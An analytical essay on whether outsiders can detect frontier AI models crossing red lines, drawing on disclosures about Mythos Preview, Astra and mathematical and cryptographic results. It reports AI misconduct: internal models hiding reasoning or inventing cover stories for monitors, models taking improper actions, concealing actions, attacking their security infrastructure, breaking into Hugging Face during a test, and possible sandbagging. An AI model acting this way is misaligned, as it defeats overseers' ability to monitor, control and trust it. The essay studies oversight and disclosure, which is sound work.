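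Anthropic told investors that its success depended largely on developing the best frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). It also told them that its models wrote "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly did its research (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic said this in a warning about what could go wrong if those models misbehaved, but it is also evidence that the company's business plan is working.

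A company that sells shares on this basis benefits if investors believe in its internal models. This complicates the calculation, because b now depends partly on V. The more useful a model is while it is secret, the more the shares should be worth once investors hear about it.

An announcement is still only a partial substitute for a product, because it can support the share price for a while but doesn't produce revenue. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One of them, a startup founder, thought people overrated the chance of companies keeping their best models secret, because the companies had to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue.

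Announcing such a model can attract customers, though. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave around 40 organisations access for defensive cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, said that this approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world" (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). Because these officers influence what large companies buy, the announcement could win Anthropic business even though most of its customers couldn't use the model.

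A developer can also gain publicity while disclosing little. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) shows that OpenAI's October post about mathematical results from an unreleased model drew 15.2 million views. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, complained that OpenAI had said nothing about the model's architecture, its failure rate or the procedure behind the results. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether its skill extended beyond mathematics. This was close to an ideal announcement for OpenAI, with a large b and a small c. It was much less useful to anyone trying to police a red line, because the company could show off one ability without revealing the others.

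Prestige should help with recruitment too, since researchers who want to work with the strongest models need to know which company has them. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities, and sceptics among them said companies had an incentive to exaggerate. If so, announcements are unreliable, because companies may overstate what their models can do while that is good for business and understate it once it could get them into trouble.

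Developers can also benefit in their dealings with governments. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can earn policymakers' trust by disclosing how it uses and controls its internal models, partly because others can check its later claims against those disclosures. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer companies access to energy and better security in return for information about internal systems. A company that wants particular rules for its industry will also find it easier to argue for them if officials believe it has already seen what future AI systems can do.

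### Why companies hold models back

A developer may withhold a model because it considers the model dangerous, can't afford to serve it to customers, hasn't finished testing it or wants to keep the advantage for itself. These reasons look the same from the outside, but the reason affects whether the company will tell anyone the model exists.

A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous has good reason to announce it, since doing so makes the company look responsible and can give people time to prepare. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 because people might use it to produce convincing fake text, and Anthropic gave similar reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. According to AI Frontiers, the months before a release can serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar one.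 This works only if the company tells at least the defenders about the model.

But outsiders can't easily check the stated reason. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse of Mythos but thought the company probably also lacked the chips to serve it at scale. Early estimates suggested Mythos could cost users about five times as much as Opus. Both explanations may be true, but a company would much rather publicly cite danger than expense as its reason for not releasing a model.

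A company that serves a model to customers gives up the research it could have done with the same chips. This trade-off came up in ten of the 25 interviews in Field and colleagues' study. One researcher who had left a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If he is right, selling that computing to a customer for less than $1 million would leave the company worse off. This is a strong reason to keep a model for internal use, but not a reason to hide it.

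Unfinished testing is usually a temporary reason for not selling a model. A company that is still testing may say nothing simply because it would rather make one announcement, when it has a product to sell. The delay can still be long. Stix and colleagues cite Voice Engine, which OpenAI finished in late 2022 and did not make public until early 2024.

Competitive advantage gives a company the most reason to conceal a model, and it was the reason raised most often in Field and colleagues' interviews, coming up in 12 of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that automating scarce expertise gives companies advantages "too valuable to forego". Companies can have these advantages and still earn revenue. One PhD student expected them to train a large model, never release it, and distil it into cheaper models for customers.

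Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews as a reason to release such models, and competitive advantage came up in slightly more as a reason to keep them internal. These are forecasts by people close to the industry, and the sample was small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to take part, and a single author drew up the categories of reasons.

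By late 2026, danger had become a possible reason for never releasing a model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

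Staff were debating whether the companies should use future frontier models only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Others thought they could keep the models internal and give outsiders some of the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company promised to tell the public about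 models it kept internal.

Her sources were anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so it is hard to know what "far more powerful" means. The phrase suggests a larger gap than the tests from the spring and summer showed. The models may have improved since then, or staff may see abilities that the tests miss. The account of the debate is better supported, because many people described it and neither company disputed it in its reply.

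Caution and commercial advantage both favor keeping the strongest models internal, so if the companies do that, outsiders won't be able to tell from the decision alone which motive prevailed. Anthropic's spokesperson was right that withholding a model doesn't make it safe. As Stix and colleagues point out, companies invest in safety partly because it improves their reputation and makes their products more useful to customers, and both incentives are weaker for a model that customers never see.

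### When an announcement would be a confession

Developers gain something by announcing models they don't sell. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done it repeatedly, and they continued after the government's intervention in June. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, and OpenAI published its mathematical results in October. In the terms of the simple model, the companies must often have judged b to be larger than c + s.

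But s was close to zero for most of these announcements. Few binding prohibitions on AI capabilities were in force, and the June order concerned access to released models. No company had to weigh the publicity against a punishment for having built the model. The record therefore shows how developers behave when disclosure is mostly good for business. It is also incomplete, because it contains only the models they chose to mention.

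Regulation could reverse the incentive to announce progress in automated AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's Sam Altman set public goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Today such statements impress investors and recruits. If governments adopted the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement, a company that announced it had reached the second goal could be supplying evidence against itself, and a more impressive claim would be a more serious admission.

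In the simple model, the company keeps V whatever happens, but a government that learns of a forbidden model may order the company to stop using it. If announcing the model adds a chance p of losing all its internal value, the company should announce only if b is greater than c + s + pV. With b at 10, c at 5, V at 100 and no other penalty, a 5% chance of such an order is enough to cancel the gain from announcing. If V is 1,000, a 0.5% chance is enough. V now affects the decision, and the companies with the most valuable internal models have the most reason to keep quiet about them.

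The June order is a partial precedent for this. According to DW, it applied to Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals, so it interrupted some of the company's internal use as well as its sales. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a ban on a model that had crossed a red line might be permanent.

A company also has less reason to stay silent if it expects someone to find out. Suppose that the penalty for a breach is 20 whether or not the company admits it, that admitting it makes the penalty certain, and that discovery doesn't threaten V. With b at 10 and c at 5, the company does better by confessing only if the chance of discovery is above 75%. If the penalty for a concealed breach is 60 and the penalty for an admitted one stays at 20, the threshold falls to 25%. Governments could therefore make confession worthwhile by treating it more leniently than concealment, but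 only if companies believed they had a real chance of getting caught.

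## What have companies chosen to say about unreleased models?

Frontier developers talk about their unreleased models fairly often. They usually say much more about what a model achieved, such as a proof or an exam score, than about what it can do in general, how often it fails, how much computing power and human help it had, how staff use it and what keeps it under control. Someone who wants to know whether a model breaches a red line mostly needs the second kind of information, because red lines concern a model's abilities and uses, and a single success reveals only a small part of either.

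The table compares the best-known voluntary disclosures from July 2025 to December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI made all of them, so they provide little evidence about how other developers behave.

| Disclosure | What the company said about the model | When internal use began | Could outsiders judge it against a red line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Experimental, built for general reasoning | Unknown | No |
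| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Name, test results, internal uses, misbehaviour, safeguards | Before 7 April; Anthropic was testing it by 26 March | Partly |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Name, danger threshold, results of hacking tests, safeguards | Before 7 August | Yes for cyberattack, if they trusted OpenAI's evidence |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | That it was Claude | Unknown | No |
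| Topology papers, December 2026 | That it was an internal model | Unknown | No |
| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | That the models were unreleased | Unknown | No, but they had reason to ask questions |

### Results in mathematics

On 19 July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Fewer than 9% of contestants do as well (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*). Wei said the model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). It solved five of the six problems.

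Three former medallists graded the proofs, but OpenAI had arranged the grading itself. Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reported that a Google DeepMind researcher was among those who questioned the claim. The model scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold that year, so a stricter grader who deducted one more point would have reduced the result to silver.

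Wei said much less about the model. He credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and more computing power while the model works on a problem. Both were already common at frontier developers, and The Decoder (2025) noted that OpenAI's approach remained unclear. The only clue to the model's age came from another OpenAI researcher, who said that ChatGPT agent, which had just launched, ran on an earlier version with an older base model. OpenAI's newest product was therefore behind its research, but outsiders couldn't tell by how many months.

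OpenAI gained credit for being first. The contest's organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, but OpenAI announced its result nine days early, amid rumours that Google DeepMind had also won gold. Like He Jiankui, OpenAI needed publicity to benefit from its achievement. But it could claim the medal without revealing much about the model. No proposed red line mentions mathematics, and the score couldn't show what else the model could do.

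The results became much stronger in 2026. In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. The conjecture is that all the function's important zeros lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that "an unreleased research version of Claude" raised the figure to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the work, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

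A full proof came about three months later anyway. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

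The public can therefore be confident in the proof while knowing very little about the model that produced it. Alpöge credited Claude, but neither Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) nor The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) identifies the version. He may have used the research model from August, a newer one, or one that customers could buy. Conrey, who had examined the August paper before Anthropic announced it, told reporters that this time he had seen only Alpöge's remarks and had asked for a manuscript.

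The division of labour between Alpöge and Claude is also unclear. Alpöge recalls guiding the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement depends on whether AI systems can do research without human assistance, and nobody can work that out from a finished proof.

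Anthropic had some control over the timing as well. Alpöge found the proof late on a Sunday and messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce". He announced the proof on the Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically. The news came too late to raise the offer price, but it gave the newly listed company a historic achievement.

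Two weeks later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In six papers dated 4 December, it constructed four-dimensional spaces that can be deformed into an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Faisal's *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that the papers list OpenAI as the only author and came from an internal model that the company has neither named nor released. OpenAI calls the collection that includes these papers "raw research data". It also published a Lean proof, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean's checker accepted the central theorem in a separate public build.

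Mathematics is well suited to this kind of announcement because anyone with enough skill, or with the proof assistant Lean, can check a proof without knowing where it came from. The company can therefore get credit for the result while keeping its method secret. He Jiankui had to explain what he had done to the embryos to get credit, because the twins looked like any other babies.

Companies sometimes reveal how much computing a result took. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it said that an unreleased model had needed 88 hours and 10,000 agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The results OpenAI released in October took much less computing,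 on average the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use each, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

The October release also included enough information to estimate a success rate, which answers part of Marcus's complaint about it. The model produced results on 372 of the 4,000 problems it attempted, and OpenAI considered 63% of those fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the total. But OpenAI supplied the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372, so outsiders couldn't see how the model produced the rest.

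Anthropic gave a more useful description of an internal model after its agents wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took just under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. Anthropic said the internal research model it used was "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", so outsiders who know the public model can judge roughly how strong the internal one is. A company could include such a comparison in most announcements without revealing how it built the model.

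### The cryptography statement

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December concerns an ability much closer to a red line and gives even less detail. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker too long to solve. The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics "while testing unreleased models". They did not name the models or the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers.

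The companies also said they were withholding their methods and "exact discovery timelines". Outsiders know only that the discoveries came "in recent months", not how long the models had existed or how long the companies waited before telling the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the encryption flaws their models had found, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government went public first. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat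 to systems protecting sensitive information.

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), these conflicting warnings rattled markets, and the companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm people. The disclosure was only partly voluntary, because Anthropic and OpenAI had less to gain from silence once the government had pointed to American AI companies. By speaking, they could reassure the public, take credit for acting responsibly and encourage others to adopt the new standards. They said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years as previously planned.

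Anthropic had been much more open about a similar discovery in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named two algorithms for which Anthropic's researchers had found better attacks using Mythos Preview, and it explained both attacks. The algorithms were HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December weaknesses did concern cryptography in use, so a detailed account might have helped attackers. The companies therefore had a good reason to say less, but this means outsiders may learn least about the most dangerous abilities.

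A mathematical weakness is not yet an attack, and whether the models crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks also depends on how much they did on their own, which is unclear. In the joint statement, the companies credit their researchers with finding the weaknesses, whereas ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models. The discovery is weak evidence of a breach if experts did most of the work with some help from a model, and much stronger evidence if the models worked mostly alone. The companies said they were adding safeguards to their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks, so they evidently thought an unreleased model could be dangerous too.

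### Mythos Preview

Anthropic disclosed far more about Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it published the model's system card and an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which considers whether the model might misuse its position inside an organisation. The possible dangers included sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and escaping from the company's control.

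According to the assessment, Anthropic staff relied heavily on the model for research, model training, security and other work. It often acted as an autonomous agent, sometimes without frequent human interaction. It could use computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration, so the company couldn't rely on restricted access alone.

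Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed that the model had been willing to take improper actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they were doing. The company reported errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think the errors created significant risks with this model, but it said the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable ones.

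This much detail also gives outsiders something to check. Three days after publication, Anthropic amended the document to clarify that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the monitoring, and it could come up only because Anthropic had described the tests.

Anthropic still redacted passages that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. One redaction, made to protect intellectual property, is in the discussion of why experience with earlier models suggested that this one was unlikely to have dangerous goals, which is one of the arguments a sceptic would most want to examine. Technical staff could read the full text, and Anthropic said it would show it to some external reviewers and ask them whether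 the redactions were appropriate.

The date when internal use began is harder to establish. Anthropic deployed the model to its own staff first, then to a small group of customers. Fortune reported on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement, that the company was testing it. By 7 April the model was in heavy use for several kinds of work, which suggests that staff had been using it for at least a few weeks, but the evidence doesn't establish a starting date. The public received the risk assessment only after the internal deployment was well under way. If the assessment had revealed a breach, outsiders would have learned about it too late to prevent it.

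An outsider could still use the documents to consider several red lines. Mythos Preview helped with research and model training, but Anthropic described it as a tool that its staff used, not a system that designed its successor without them. By that description, it did not breach the Beijing line on self-improvement. Anthropic also explained why it believed the model couldn't deceive its developers well enough to invalidate their evidence, which bears directly on the Beijing line on deception. The line on cyberattacks is less clear-cut, because Anthropic described the model as very capable at hacking and at getting around restrictions. The organisations with access could check at least some of its abilities in this area themselves.

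All of these judgements depend heavily on Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to make the announcement. But a company interested only in publicity could have described the model's hacking skills and left out its own mistakes.

### Astra

OpenAI has come closer than any other developer to reporting that it was nearing a red line. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it planned to release, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It told a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

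OpenAI had set the threshold itself in its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human intervention. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

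OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of testing, so the public found out within about a day. The company could move this quickly partly because it didn't wait for proof. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer reports when it can no longer show that a model is safely below the threshold. This is close to what the Beijing scientists wanted when they placed the burden of proof on developers.

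OpenAI's August statement contained no test scores and mostly described precautions, such as isolated test environments and monitors that read the model's reasoning. In it, OpenAI also disclosed that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Some staff must have been working with the model under weaker controls, though OpenAI did not say for how long.

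OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided the evidence on 1 September, confirming that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included information about those flaws, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

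Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI also published results about the model's behaviour, including an experiment that gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI left further details for the system card it would publish at launch, but disclosed that it had held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra and had restarted one on 28 August. This disclosure alerted rivals to the run, despite the risk that Charnock and colleagues had described.

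On a plain reading, a model that meets OpenAI's threshold also breaches the Beijing line on cyberattack, since it can attack well-defended critical systems on its own. OpenAI's evidence leaves some doubt about whether Astra meets the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples came from browsers and one operating system. The threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI wrote in its summary that Astra worked without a person "guiding each step". An expert could choose the target, set up the tools and then leave the model alone, which would fit the summary but perhaps not meet the threshold. Outsiders can debate these points because OpenAI published its definition and some of its evidence.

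Astra did not breach the Global Call's version, because OpenAI planned to control the release. The company would first give Astra's most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers, then to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's caution delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The company said it made the August announcement because it believed in being transparent with the public and with safety and security experts. It also had commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in early September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to persuade investors that they were growing quickly while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. The Astra announcements helped OpenAI do both, because they advertised a much stronger model and showed the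 company taking precautions.

OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that reached the threshold, but the company could still release the model once it considered these sufficient. Astra is therefore good evidence that a developer will quickly report a dangerous capability when the main consequence is a delay.

### When companies describe the system

Two things help explain why the developers of Mythos Preview and Astra said so much about them. Outsiders were going to use both models, so neither company could have kept its model's hacking skills secret for long, and warning people early gave defenders time to prepare. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, which it didn't intend to release, but in much less detail.

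Both companies also had written policies that specified what to look for. OpenAI's framework defined the threshold that Astra reached, and Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy. A mathematical breakthrough doesn't trigger a comparable procedure, so the company or even an individual researcher can decide what to say about the model. This suggests developers describe their systems more fully when they have committed to a procedure in advance. But the companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them.

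The difference matters because a result can only show what a model is able to do. If a company published a working attack that its model had devised and carried out alone, outsiders would have good evidence that the model had crossed the Beijing line on cyberattack. But no number of proofs could show that the model was unable to do this. To judge that, outsiders need to know which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, how hard it tried to bring them out, and what it found.

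A company may describe one model fully and say very little about another. Before the Astra announcements, agents running an OpenAI hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI made clear that Astra was not involved. On 1 September, the day OpenAI published its evidence about Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that another unreleased model had played a key role in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated that model but had not publicly named it.

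## Can product launches and benchmark scores show that a red line has been crossed?

Outsiders can test a model as soon as it goes on sale, even if the developer has said little about it. These tests can show that some red lines have been crossed, but they usually come months after the model gained the ability, and they cover only the version on sale. They work worst for the red line on self-improvement, because a benchmark score doesn't show whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model.

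### What a launch leaves out

Suppose that partway through training, a model becomes able to attack well-defended computer systems on its own. The developer notices in internal tests a few weeks later, gives the model to its staff and adds safeguards. It puts the model on sale about four months after the model gained the ability, and only then can outsiders start testing it. If the red line forbids the ability itself, as the Beijing scientists' does, the developer has already been in breach for those four months.

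The public version of a model also differs from the version used inside the company. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate programs that block them. When such a model refuses to write an attack, the tester learns something about the safeguards but little about whether the model could write one. Staff may face fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, mentions the need to account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces".

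Staff also have more computing power, which makes a big difference on problems where success is rare but easy to recognise, such as finding a working attack. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, an outsider who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success and would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task, while a developer that makes 10,000 attempts with the same model is almost certain to get one. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller.

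A model used only inside a company has no launch, and launches of weaker models can make it look as if nothing has changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4.7 was about one point above the earlier trend on its capability index, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. Someone who tracked only generally available models would have seen steady progress.

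In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff can misuse it, and the model itself can misbehave during training or internal use. At the time, developers' safety policies and most outside testers concentrated on checking models just before release. METR compared this to crash-testing cars, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. It wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and to publish how they would handle the risks of unreleased models. It still supported testing before release, and it conceded that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

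Developers have since started doing some of this. METR objected in 2025 that they built models in secret and announced them only at release, but Anthropic and OpenAI have now described Mythos Preview, Model 2 and Astra without waiting for a release. Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed. It may make that determination well after staff start using the model. The danger is also less hypothetical now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

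### Breaches that leave no trace in a score

Benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked, so they suit red lines on abilities. For example, a high score on realistic hacking tasks is good evidence that a model can hack. Other red lines concern what a model does without being asked, or how much control people have over it. A model's score on a coding test would be the same whether or not it sought power. Whether staff can shut a model down depends partly on the computers it runs on. A model can also mislead its testers by doing badly on purpose, so a low score is poor evidence that it hasn't crossed the red line on deception.

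Self-improvement is even harder to detect from launches and benchmark scores, because the red line concerns how a company makes its models. Suppose two developers release models with identical scores on every benchmark. People designed one model with some help from AI, while AI agents designed, trained and tested the other with no human help. Only the second developer has breached the Beijing line, and no test of the two products could show which developer that was.

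Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how far AI is speeding up AI development, and it offers internal evidence instead. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

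One of its examples nearly matches the wording of the red line. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. It is debatable whether that counts as human assistance, and readers can judge only because Anthropic explained who did what.

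Internal evidence has its own weaknesses. Anthropic warned that its figures on lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited there was of little use as evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Employees' sense of their own speed can also differ greatly from the company's overall pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and it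 may not work.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has tried to define the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. Crossing this threshold calls for stronger precautions rather than a halt, so it isn't a red line. But a regulator enforcing a red line on self-improvement would face the same measurement problems.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the company can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It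 must also be plausible that automation substantially caused the doubling, in a way that seems likely to speed progress up further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, which multiplies the effective scale of its training by 9. At double the rate, the company would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. Doubling what each researcher produces might not double the rate, because research also depends on computing power and on ideas that work.

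Outsiders can estimate the rate of progress from public benchmark scores if they wait long enough. Identifying the cause is much harder for them, since more chips or better staff can also speed up progress. Anthropic can investigate the cause by checking its own records and asking the people involved.

Even people with access to internal evidence have disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private version's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

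On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. If the July models crossed the threshold, the public first learned of it from an outside evaluator nearly four months later, and only because Anthropic had allowed METR to carry out the assessment.

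The estimated rate is also uncertain. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's capability index put the acceleration at about 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

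Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might instead come from a later shift to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes comments on METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024. Few people credited AI agents, which weren't good enough then, and the usual explanation was reasoning models. METR had evidence that bears on Anthropic's case, but wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see that evidence have little basis for deciding whether agents or reasoning models caused the acceleration.

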